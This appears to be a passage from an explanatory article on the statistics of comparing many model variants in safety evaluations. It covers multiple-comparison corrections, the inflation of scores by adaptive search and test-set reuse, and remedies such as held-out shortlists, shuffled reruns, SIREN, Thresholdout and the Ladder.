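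Dividing by standard errors didn't always help. In one set of simulations, the best strategies were also the noisiest. With 20 of the 40 strategies better than the benchmark and correlations of 0.5, a single round without the division found 11.0 of them and the full procedure found 16.3. With the division, they found 13.1 and 13.9. Without the division, the noisy winners raised the cut-off in the first round, but once they had passed, their noise no longer affected later rounds. A developer can't count on this pattern, because the noisy variants in a safety evaluation may be bad ones. Bad variants never pass, so they stay in the comparison in every round, whereas Hansen's rule discounts them from the start. Both refinements can be used in the same test.

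### How the corrections perform on small evaluations

The theory behind these bootstrap methods assumes many items. While developing evalstats, an open-source Python toolkit, Arawjo (2026) tested the methods on small evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The simulations compared 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, on pass/fail items, scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Each setting had 500 simulated evaluations.

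Arawjo compared every condition with every other, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 conditions. Comparing 20 variants with one fixed baseline takes only 20. The power figures measure how often the truly best condition differed significantly from all the others, so they describe a harder task than the developer's.

The results below are family-wise error rates on pass/fail items at a nominal 5%. "Max-T" is a single-round bootstrap test on the largest standardized difference, and Romano–Wolf is its multi-round version. They have the same error rate here because their first rounds are identical.

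| Items | Holm | Max-T and Romano–Wolf | Westfall–Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Holm was far too cautious on small evaluations, partly because Arawjo gave it p-values from McNemar's mid-p test, a standard test for paired pass/fail results that was itself conservative with few items. Westfall–Young, the permutation method, stayed closest to 5% overall but exceeded it at 50 items. It was also the slowest, taking about half a second per analysis of continuous scores, compared with 14 milliseconds for Romano–Wolf. The difference matters in a simulation with thousands of runs but hardly at all to a developer who runs the test once.

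The differences in power were small:

| Method | Pass/fail items | Scores from 0 to 1 | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 21.9% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| Max-T | 21.9% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
| Romano–Wolf | 22.8% | 41.5% | 40.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 22.9% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 22.8% | 41.6% | 40.5% |

Shaffer's method improves on Holm's without resampling, by using logical connections between comparisons. For example, if A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. Shaffer's method matched the best resampling methods on simulated data and beat them on real pass/fail results from language models, where its power was 15.1% compared with 14.3% for Romano–Wolf. Comparisons with a single baseline have no such connections, since A can beat the baseline whether or not B does. Shaffer's method then gives the same answers as Holm's, so a developer with one baseline would choose between Holm's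 method and resampling.

These results probably understate how much resampling would help a developer with 40 similar checkpoints. If all the conditions in a simulation are equally similar, two differences that share a condition have a correlation of plus or minus 0.5, and two that share none are uncorrelated. At correlations of this size or smaller, the bootstrap cut-off is only slightly below Bonferroni's. When gains have a correlation of 0.89, the bootstrap can lower the cut-off much further.

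Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf only for sets of about 30 items or more, because its error rate is unstable on smaller sets. On the real pass/fail data, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8% with 10 items, 4.6% with 15 and 2.5% with 30. Below 30 items, Arawjo prefers Shaffer's method, whose error rate on the same data was between 0.4% and 1.9%.

Resampling also didn't help with confidence intervals that must all hold at once. Arawjo compared max-T resampling with the Šidák correction, which widens each interval so that all of them would hold together 95% of the time if they were independent. With 15 pass/fail items, all the max-T intervals contained their true differences in only 78% of simulations, compared with 99.5% for Šidák. Max-T came closer to 95% only at around 200 items.

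Bootstrap intervals can fail badly with real prompts. Arawjo ran eight prompts for sorting support tickets on a small Google model, then repeatedly drew 20 of the 120 tickets. Even with a Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With the toolkit's recommended formula, also Šidák-corrected, this happened in 0.6% of draws. But the formula was so conservative that it ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

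Even with thirty or more items, Romano–Wolf can produce too many false positives when nearly all the results are passes or nearly all are failures. Arawjo therefore advises against it if any condition has fewer than five results of the rarer kind. Safety evaluations can easily fall below that number. A variant that passes 397 of 400 items has only three failures, so by this rule the developer should instead correct the separate p-values with Shaffer's method, which is the same as Holm's when there is one baseline.

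## Why does the test fail when variants are designed after seeing earlier scores?

The Reality Check and related permutation tests assume that the scores did not influence which variants exist. An *adaptive search* breaks this assumption because the developer uses earlier variants' scores to design later ones. If every variant is tested on the same items, such a search can produce a large and highly significant gain when there is no real improvement, even if the developer counts every variant. Leaving out discarded variants also makes the p-value wrong, but the developer can correct that by including them.

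### Picking a winner from a fixed list

The developer with 40 checkpoints can look at all the scores before choosing a winner, because the training plan fixed the list in advance. Random search over training settings is also safe, because earlier scores don't affect which settings it tries. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models this way. In each run they drew 30 random settings for a model, then compared picking the best one on the test set with picking it on separate validation data. Picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a large set of images, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples. These increases reflect the ordinary luck of picking the best of 30, which a family test can allow for.

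They also found that the ranking of models hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. But when only one model was tuned on it, that model overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. A developer who compares the best of 40 variants with a single untouched baseline is likewise giving only one side an advantage.

### Leaving out the discarded variants

Suppose the developer tests variant 17 as part of a family of two and doesn't mention the other 38. If the variants are independent, the p-value is about 3.5%, and the developer announces an improvement. With all 40 in the family, the p-value is about 50%. The 38 missing variants came from the same fixed plan, so including them fully corrects the test. To include them, the developer needs their item-by-item results or the running maxima that White's method stores.

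Outsiders usually can't make this repair. Chatbot Arena is a public website that scores models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The paper counts 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A reader who sees only the published score can't tell how many variants the company tested.

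To measure how much a second submission can help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, but that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality. The identical copies are also better evidence than the paper's simulation, because the paper puts the simulated benefit at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

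Publishing every score, as the paper recommends, would put the missing variants back into the family. That would solve much of the problem on Chatbot Arena, where each variant gets new votes, mostly on new questions. If a company designs its tenth variant after seeing nine scores, that variant is still scored on votes that had no part in its design. Publishing would help less with a fixed set of 400 prompts, because the tenth variant is tested on the same prompts that shaped its design.

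### A majority vote of coin tossers

An extreme example shows what can go wrong. An evaluation has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and none of the models knows anything about them.

1. Let 201 models answer every question by tossing a coin, and score each one.
2. Reverse all the answers of any model that scored below half.
3. Build a final variant that gives the majority answer of the 201 models on each question.

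Before reversal, a model's number of right answers minus its number of wrong answers has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √n, where n is the number of questions. Reversing the low scorers makes every negative difference positive. The average difference is then √(2n/π), the mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and that standard deviation. For n = 1,000 this is about 25, so a typical model has about 513 right answers and 487 wrong ones.

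Each model's advantage is tiny, but the majority vote adds up all of them. On any one question, the k models cast on average k√(2/(πn)) more right votes than wrong ones. That is about 5 votes for k = 201. The standard deviation of this margin is about √k, or 14 votes. The majority is right when the margin is positive, so the final variant's expected score is

Φ(5.07/14.2) = Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 64%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. On new questions, the final variant would score 50% on average, because it is still tossing coins.

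The best of about 200 independent guessers reaches 55.5% only 5% of the time, so the final variant passes the family test easily. Adding the reversed version of every model to the family raises the cut-off only to about 55.8%.

| Coin-tossing models | Expected best single score, before reversals | 5% cut-off, counting the final variant | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53.1% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
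| 101 | 54.0% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| 201 | 54.3% | 55.5% | 64.0% |
| 401 | 54.7% | 55.8% | 69.3% |

Picking the best of k models inflates a score roughly in proportion to √((log k)/n), whereas combining them by vote inflates it in proportion to √(k/n). The cut-off therefore barely rises as the developer adds models, while the score of the vote keeps rising.

The bootstrap can't detect the problem because it redraws the questions but keeps the reversals that the original questions produced. Shuffling the answer key fails for a similar reason. The final variant gets about 50% against a random key, so its 64% on the real key looks significant. In a narrow sense the test is right to reject guessing, since the final variant's answers carry information about these 1,000 correct answers, but that information came from the 201 scores and doesn't help on any other question.

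Constructions of this kind go back to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on keeping scores in machine-learning competitions reliable. Their version keeps the better-scoring random answer lists and discards the others instead of reversing them, and its advantage also grows as √(k/n). In their experiment, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The combined list did far better than chance on those 4,000 and stayed near 50% on the other 8,000. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) calls the method the *majority attack*, but a developer could do something similar without intending to cheat. For example, they could merge checkpoints by averaging their parameters, with more weight on the checkpoints that scored well, or try 50 small additions to a system prompt and keep those that raised the score.

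A merge of real checkpoints would gain less by luck than the merge in this example, because checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same items. A vote can average away the coin tossers' errors because those errors are unrelated. If all 201 models were identical copies, the majority vote would score only about 51.3%. Merging may also produce a better model, but the developer can't distinguish a real improvement from a lucky one by running the family test on the items that guided the merge.

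### The variants that might have existed

The count of 202 variants is too small because it leaves out the variants the developer would have built if the earlier scores had been different. The developer could have reversed each of the 201 models or left it alone, so the method could have produced any of 2²⁰¹ final variants, about 3 × 10⁶⁰. A Bonferroni correction for that many would require a score of about 76%, so the final variant, at 64%, would correctly fail.

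A less extreme search adds fewer possibilities. Suppose a developer scores 20 variants, then makes 20 more by adjusting the winner's settings according to a fixed rule. This creates only 40 variants, but any of the first 20 could have won, and each winner would have led to a different second batch. The method could therefore have produced any of 20 + 20 × 20 = 420 different variants. On the 400-item evaluation, the passing score is 86.0% for the best of 40 independent variants and would be about 87.3% for the best of 420.

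The number of possible variants grows very quickly if every exact score can affect the next design. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) counts up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models at the end of k rounds, since each score on n items can take n + 1 values. For 40 rounds on 400 items, that is more than 10¹⁰¹. A person who chooses the next design after seeing the results also follows some rule, but nobody can write it down, so nobody can list the variants it would have produced from other scores.

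White argues that a test can still detect a real improvement among a long list of models, but this requires the collection to be limited in complexity. The argument doesn't apply to the majority vote, whose possible outcomes are so varied that it reaches 64%.

### Why reused test sets held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, designing new models after seeing how old ones scored. Studies from 2019 found that this had not made their published accuracies meaningless, as it would have if the researchers had gained as much from it as the majority vote does.

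Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet ones. But a change in the images explains most of the drop, and models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where entrants see a public score but a private test set decides the prize. They found little sign of overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), and public scores predicted the private ranking well, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). Blum and Hardt had seen the same in a single contest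 with 200 teams and 1,785 usable entries, where the 50 leading entries tended to do slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones.

Mania and colleagues attribute the result to the models' similarity. On average, two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they made errors independently. Searching among similar models gives fewer separate chances to exploit luck. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers mostly check whether a new model beats the previous best one, which reveals much less about the test set than using every score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is harder when there are many answer options. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so learning that an answer is wrong reveals little about the right one, whereas on a yes-or-no question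 it reveals the right answer.

This is good evidence that ordinary research on image classifiers is far from the worst case, but part of the protection came from ImageNet's large test set. With its 50,000 images, about 257,000 models chosen in advance could all have measured accuracies within 1 point of their true values with 95% probability. Mania and colleagues calculate that similarity among the models raises this number about fourfold. With 400 items, the standard error is 2 points, and even a single model's measured accuracy is usually off by more than 1 point. The majority vote of 201 coin tossers would average about 52% on 50,000 yes-or-no questions and about 71% on 400.

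Another safeguard in the Kaggle contests was that entrants knew a private test set would decide the prize, so they had little reason to pursue lucky scores on the public one. A developer who reports the same score that guided the search doesn't have this safeguard.

### Automated search and small evaluations

Language models now propose, score and rewrite prompts with little human help, so a search can use the same items hundreds of times in a day. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this *adaptive benchmarking*. They distinguish between which candidate looked best on the search items and how the whole procedure would perform on new items if it were run again. A claim about safety in use depends on the second question.

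A rising best score during the search isn't evidence of progress. The optimizer in *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) stores each prompt's validation score and keeps the highest-scoring prompt until another scores higher. The best score can therefore never fall, even if every edit is useless. For this reason, *SPLICE* treats the winner's validation score as biased upward and reports scores on separate test items.

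*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports results for 17 prompts rewritten by an automated optimizer that had learned from its successes and failures on the validation items. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on those items and by 5.2 points on test items the optimizer had not used, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gain shrank only from 2.9 points to 2.6, but on the other benchmarks it shrank from 15.0 to 8.9. Three of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation items did not improve on the test items.

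A very small validation set can help find a better prompt even if its scores are poor estimates of how good the prompts are. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 tasks to improve an AI agent that writes research reports. On 500 new tasks about other topics, the agent's average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the 24 tasks was larger, which the paper attributes to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) scored prompts on small slices of data. On unused rows, the chosen prompt usually still beat the average candidate, by a median of 1.7 points. But the prompts' ranking on the slice had a median correlation of only 0.20 with their ranking on the unused rows.

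Agents that carry out machine-learning research show a similar effect. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, cite earlier experiments in which such agents' Kaggle medal rate was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when they picked their final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. Some of that difference is luck on the test set, since the same scores chose the entry and earned the medal. They conclude that the problem came from noisy evaluation and not from agents memorizing the data. Even without memorization, noise is enough to inflate a developer's best reported score.

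In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found little overfitting when research agents could see only their validation scores. They suggest that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for accidental details of the validation set. Their classification tasks had at least 5,000 validation items each. But when the agents could open the validation data and were told to maximize the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

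Safety developers often have similar access, because they read the responses that failed. Suppose the baseline fails 80 of the 400 prompts, and the developer writes training examples aimed at those 80. The next variant passes 60 of them and still passes the other 320, for a score of 95%. With 60 wins and no losses, sign flips give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸, and adding 40 earlier variants to the family would hardly weaken the result. But the p-value would be the same whether the new variant had learned to refuse a whole class of harmful requests or only those 60 and close copies of them, so its pass rate on new prompts could be 95% or still 80%.

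## What can a developer do after an adaptive search?

A family test on the search items leaves out the variants the developer would have built if the scores had been different. The developer can account for them by repeating the whole search on shuffled results, or make them irrelevant by testing the final variants on items the search never used. Other methods reuse the search items, but they apply to narrower questions or need far more items than most safety evaluations have.

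### Rerunning the search on shuffled data

To measure how much luck a search can produce, the developer treats it as one procedure, with results going in and a winner coming out:

1. Run the search and record the final winner's gain.
2. Shuffle the results in a way that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true.
3. Run the search again from the beginning, designing each new variant from the shuffled scores, and record the final winner's shuffled gain.
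4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times. If b of the reruns do at least as well as the real search, the p-value is (1 + b)/(R + 1).

The developer can repeat every step of the search with each shuffled answer key. For the coin tossers, different models then score below half and have their answers reversed, and the new majority vote also scores about 64%. The original 64% is therefore typical of chance. It looked impressive when the developer kept the finished vote fixed and shuffled only the key.

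When the candidates exist before anyone looks at the data, a permutation test only needs to rescore them. Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads, which are small components of Mistral-7B, for the one whose representation of demographic groups best matched the groups' real survey answers. With the group labels shuffled, the best head's correlation exceeded a threshold of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes, only 5% of the time. Each shuffle required only recomputing 1,024 correlations. An adaptive search has no fixed list of candidates, so each shuffle requires a new search.

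With R reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), so a developer needs at least 19 reruns to reach 5%. With exactly 19, the test fails if even one rerun matches or beats the real search. If 2% of shuffled searches would do so, the real search passes only 68% of the time. With 99 reruns, it can pass even if four match or beat it, which raises its chance of passing to 95%.

The search has to be automated because every rerun must follow the same rules for turning scores into new variants and for deciding when to stop. A person rerunning the search by hand would remember the real scores, which could influence their choices. If the developer made even one decision by hand in the original search, such as dropping a dataset that seemed to be hurting the scores, the script has to include a rule for that decision too.

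If a search produced 40 fine-tuned variants, rerunning it 19 times requires training 760 more variants and grading 304,000 more responses to the 400 items. That may be acceptable for short prompts and a small model, but it usually isn't for fine-tuning.

A refusal benchmark has no answer key to shuffle, so the developer can use sign flips instead. Before each rerun, the script draws one sign per item and uses it for every variant in that rerun. The judge grades the responses as usual, and the script applies the flips to the grades before passing them to the search. Sign flips also work for a multiple-choice test if the developer claims an improvement over the baseline.

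The test is exact if the gains of all the variants the search could have produced are jointly symmetric. They usually aren't when the variants share a baseline. The earlier large-sample argument was for a fixed family of variants, so it doesn't show how accurate the sign flips are after an adaptive search.

Sign flips also fail when the search learns from the prompts themselves, as with the variant that learned to pass 60 of the baseline's 80 failures. The baseline fails the same 80 prompts in every rerun, so the variant learns to pass the same 60 each time. Randomly flipping the signs turns about half of those wins into losses, so the shuffled gain is near zero. The real gain of 60 items is larger than the shuffled gain in every rerun, even if the variant has learned nothing beyond those prompts.

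### Testing a frozen shortlist on held-out items

New items can detect that kind of narrow learning. The developer ends the search, picks a few variants, fixes the prompt format, the judge and the statistical test, and only then scores the variants and the baseline on held-out items. Because those items had no influence on which variants were created or chosen, the developer can treat the shortlist as fixed in advance, however the search went, and correct for multiple comparisons across only those variants.

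Suppose 3 of the 40 variants remain. The table gives approximate 5% cut-offs, assuming the variants are independent and the baseline's pass rate is exactly 80%. The last column gives the rough chance that a variant with a true pass rate of 85% reaches the cut-off.

| Variants tested | Items | Score needed | Chance that an 85% variant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, fixed in advance | 400 | 86.0% | 30% |
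| 3, shortlisted | 400 new | 84.2% | 65% |
| 1, shortlisted | 400 new | 83.3% | 80% |
| 3, shortlisted | 200 new | 86.0% | 35% |

Testing only the shortlist more than doubles the chance of confirming a real improvement. It also takes 1,600 new responses, including the baseline's, instead of the 16,400 needed to test all 40 variants against the baseline. Keeping a single variant lowers the cut-off further, but if the search's top scorer was merely lucky and the runner-up was better, the developer can't confirm the runner-up's improvement.

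A developer with only 400 items can search on 200 and hold out the rest. The cut-off for three variants on the held-out items is then 86.0%, the same as for 40 prearranged variants on all 400 items. The developer may search the first 200 items in any way, including by reading every failed response, but the search is noisier because it uses half as many items.

The held-out items should not be rewordings of the search items, so the developer should put each group of related prompts entirely on one side of the split.

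A developer can use held-out items this way only once. If all three variants fail and the developer builds another knowing their scores, the new variant depends on those items, so testing it properly requires new held-out items.

### Repeated splitting with SIREN

A developer could also split the new items in two, using one half to choose among the frozen variants and the other to measure the chosen one. The result then depends on the split. Robbani chose the best attention head on half of the demographic groups and scored it on the other half, using 200 random splits. For religion combined with party, one head was chosen 87 times, but for race combined with religion the choice was close to random.

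SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN), which Zhang and colleagues propose for adaptive benchmarking, averages over many splits. The developer freezes K variants and scores them all on a separate pool of M items. In each of R random splits, one part of the pool gives every variant k a selection score S_rk, and the other part gives it a held-out score T_rk. The selection scores determine weights that add up to 1:

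q_rk = exp(S_rk/τ) / (exp(S_r1/τ) + … + exp(S_rK/τ)).

The estimate is the weighted held-out score, averaged over the splits:

θ̂ = (1/R) Σ_r Σ_k q_rk T_rk.

The main experiments use ten splits into halves and τ = 1. All the splits come from one table of results, so they need no extra responses.

An item can affect θ̂ in two ways. In splits where it is held out, it changes the scores directly, and in the other splits it changes the weights. SIREN adds both effects into one contribution ψ_i per item, using the derivative of the weights for the second. The bootstrap then simulates the error of θ̂ as

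(1/M) Σ_i ζ_i (ψ_i − ψ̄),

where the ζ_i are independent standard normal numbers and ψ̄ is the average contribution. Two thousand such draws give a confidence interval. Using the same ζ_i for the baseline and for every search budget gives valid intervals for differences between them, and nobody has to rerun the search.

The theory holds for large pools when the weights change smoothly with the scores. Always picking the top scorer does not meet the smoothness condition. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, the nominal 95% intervals had coverage as low as 89.8% under that rule, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% under smooth weights.

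θ̂ does not estimate the winner's true score. It estimates the average performance of a rule that picks a variant at random, with probabilities given by the weights. With scores between 0 and 1 and τ = 1, those probabilities are almost equal. If three variants score 80%, 82% and 84.25%, their weights are 0.326, 0.333 and 0.341, and the estimate is close to the plain average of the shortlist. With τ = 0.01 the best variant would get a weight of about 0.89. A developer who plans to release only the top variant should keep this in mind when reading the results.

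Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They optimized prompts for 11 open models with two search methods and four budgets, which gives 176 combinations. They then compared four ways of reporting the result, first against SIREN's target and later against the target that each method is meant to estimate:

| Reported score | Average error, SIREN's target (points) | Average error, own target (points) | Correct verdicts, own target |
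|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| Top scorer of one split, on the other half | 1.67 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

A verdict is correct if it matches whether the optimized prompt actually beats the default one. When judged against its own target, reporting the highest score was as accurate as SIREN. Most of SIREN's advantage in the first comparison therefore comes from judging the other methods against something they don't measure.

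Luck added only 0.22 points to the highest score here, probably because the pools were large and prompts for one model tend to fail on the same questions. It added much more in a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, where the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average and its nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's interval, with τ = 0.1, contained its target 94% of the time.

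The intervals also treat the completed search as fixed, so they don't show what another search would find. In one test on law questions, SIREN's estimate from a single search was 34.96%, and the prompts chosen in ten complete searches averaged 35.20%. The 95% interval for the gap between SIREN's target and that average ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, which is too wide to treat the two as interchangeable.

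A developer with three frozen variants can get a more direct answer by running the ordinary family test on the new items. SIREN makes more sense for reporting how a tuning method performs at several budgets.

### Reusing one test set under strict rules

Some methods let a developer return to the same test set many times by restricting what each visit reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a *reusable holdout*. The developer can do anything with the search items but reaches a second, protected set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each variant, the program compares the scores on the two sets:

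- If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the score on the search items, which the developer already knew.
- If they differ by more, it returns the score on the protected items plus random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of about 2 points, if a variant scores 86% on the search items and 85% on the protected ones, the developer sees 86%. If a variant scores 95% on the search items and 81% on the protected ones, the developer sees a number near 81% and learns that most of the gain doesn't carry over to the protected items. The noise keeps any one protected item from having much influence on the answers. This property, called *differential privacy*, prevents later variants from fitting the protected set.

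In theory, the number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of protected items, provided that few of them trigger a correction. But the constants are so large that keeping 40 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence requires about 5 million protected items, even with a budget of one correction. A standard bound for 40 variants fixed in advance requires about 1,500. A developer with 400 items therefore can't rely on the theorem's guarantee. A smaller set than the theorem requires might still work in practice, because the theorem covers the worst case and Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones.

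SparseValidate, a stricter version by the same researchers, is much more useful for small evaluations. It answers only yes or no to questions such as whether a variant beats the baseline at a given significance level. The proof counts the possible histories of answers, because each history can lead to a different next variant. As long as every answer has been no, there is only one possible history, so the variants a developer builds during that time can be treated as if they had been fixed in advance.

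This lets the developer plan for failed attempts. With five planned attempts, each variant must reach a p-value of 1% on the held-out items, which takes a score of about 84.7% in the running case. With 40 attempts, it takes about 86%. The developer stops at the first variant that passes and reports it. A colleague or a script has to keep the items from the developer, because seeing the scores or the failed responses would create many more possible histories.

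Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. The Ladder announces a new score only if that score beats the best announced so far by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Suppose the step is 2 points and the best announced score is 80%. A variant that scores 81.5% gets the answer 80%, and one that scores 84.25% gets 84%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest step. The score to beat rises with each improvement, so few variants can change the answer, and the answers reveal little about the items.

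The Ladder's guarantee also requires large evaluations. For 40 variants on 400 items, with 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees only that the announced best score is within about 43 points of the true value, even with the best step size. A practical version replaces the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between the new variant and the previous best. Blum and Hardt compare this to a significance test at about the 15% level and call it mainly heuristic, since it doesn't correct for the number of attempts.

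On 4,000 random labels, a majority attack adapted to exploit the practical version of the Ladder scored within the range expected for the best of the same number of random answer lists. In a real contest with 3,600 public items, using the Ladder barely changed the top ten. These results are encouraging for large public leaderboards, but the Ladder only makes the reported score more accurate and doesn't provide a p-value.

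The Ladder works less well when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the allowed error, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many items. A company has the same problem if its teams query the Ladder separately and share what they learn.

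### Testing an update to the winner

A developer who has chosen a winner often trains it further and wants to know whether the update helped. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the developer can test this on the same items used to choose the winner.

When an update is compared with the winning variant on the same items, the luck that inflated the winner's lead over the baseline tends to hide the update's improvement. Suppose variant 17 truly passes 80% of prompts but scored 84.25% by luck. An equally good update whose errors are unrelated to variant 17's will score about 80%, so it will look about 4 points worse. If the update instead inherits all of variant 17's lucky passes, it will score 84.25% and show no gain.

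The developer tests the update against the winner as the baseline, using the sign-flip test for a single variant. This test compares the number of items that the update fixes with the number that it breaks. Chen and Li prove that if the update is no better than the winner, the developer will accept it at most 5% of the time, regardless of which variant won or how similar the variants are.

The proof uses only the items on which the winner and its update disagree. Each is either a fix, which the winner failed and the update passed, or a break, which is the reverse. If the update is no better, each of these items is a fix with probability at most one half. Having a fix in place of a break lowers the earlier variant's score, which makes that variant less likely to have won. Knowing that it won can therefore only make fixes less likely. This argument is stronger than saying that luck lowers the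 average gain, and it holds even in odd cases where the update inherits more luck than the winner had.

The theorem requires independent items and pass/fail marks, and the winner must be the variant with the most passes. The developer must also have fixed the update's recipe for every candidate before seeing the scores, although only the winner's update has to be trained. Chen and Li show what can happen otherwise, using an example with 19 items and two updates that are both exactly as good as the original. A developer who chooses one update in advance accepts it 2.8% of the time, but one who tests whichever scores higher on those items accepts it 5.3% of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover an update written to repair the winner's observed failures.

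The competing variants must also be independent of the items. The theorem therefore covers a training plan with 40 checkpoints followed by a planned update, but not an adaptive search on the same items. After such a search, the developer could freeze a shortlist, pick the winner on new items, and test a planned update on the same new items. Passing would show that the update beats the winner, but not that either one beats the original model.

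Reusing old items saves money because the winner has already answered them. With 256 new responses, the developer can compare the update with the winner on 256 old items, or on 128 new items that both models have to answer. Chen and Li also stop the test as soon as the remaining items can't change the decision.

They studied 224 cases, each with several candidate models and an update to the best one. In 112 of them they fixed the analysis before looking at the results. These covered two tasks unrelated to safety: sorting bank customers' questions (48 cases) and producing the correct forms of words (64 cases). Half of the updates used a recipe meant to help, and the rest used recipes meant to cause forgetting or overfitting. Accuracy on separate test data depended on how the developer decided whether to update:

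| Rule | Bank questions | Word forms |
|---|---|---|
| Test that reuses old items | 79.0% | 62.0% |
| Test on new items, equal budget | 78.8% | 62.3% |
| Always update | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Never update | 73.6% | 57.5% |

Testing the update was clearly worthwhile, but reusing the old items did not improve accuracy over a new test allowed the same number of responses. The differences were +0.23 points on bank questions and −0.22 on word forms, and both 95% intervals include zero. Most of the good updates improved accuracy by about 10 points or more, so either test could detect them. Reuse did help the developer stop earlier. On bank questions, it saved an average of 96 of the 256 responses, compared with 48 for the new test.

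The other 112 cases came from earlier experiments, and every update had improved accuracy. The reuse test accepted 99 and the new test accepted 86, which gave the reuse test an accuracy advantage of about 1 point. This fits the idea that extra comparisons matter most when a test has little data, but it is weaker evidence because Chen and Li made the comparison afterwards.

### Matching the remedy to the budget

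The right choice depends mostly on whether new items or new training runs are cheaper. The costs below are for a search that produced 40 variants on 400 items:

| Situation | Remedy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can get 400 new items | Family test on a frozen shortlist of three | 1,600 responses |
| The first attempt may well fail | Yes-or-no answers on 400 new items, five planned attempts | Up to 2,400 responses |
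| New items are unavailable, but the search is automated and cheap | At least 19 reruns on shuffled data | 760 variants and 304,000 responses |
| Many teams submit to one test set with thousands of items | The Ladder | None |
| The 40 variants and the update were planned in advance | Chen and Li's update test | 400 responses |

For most safety evaluations, the frozen shortlist is the best option. It uses far fewer resources than repeating the search, and it works however the developer arrived at the variants. It and the yes-or-no version are also the only methods here that will usually expose a model that has merely learned the search prompts, because both use held-out items. Even a test with 200 new items is worth running, although it will miss many improvements of 5 points.

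A developer who has already used every item, can't get more and can't automate the search has no valid test left. The developer can still use the winning score to guide further work, but not as evidence that the variant beats the baseline on new prompts.

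## What have studies found when they corrected the best score for selection?

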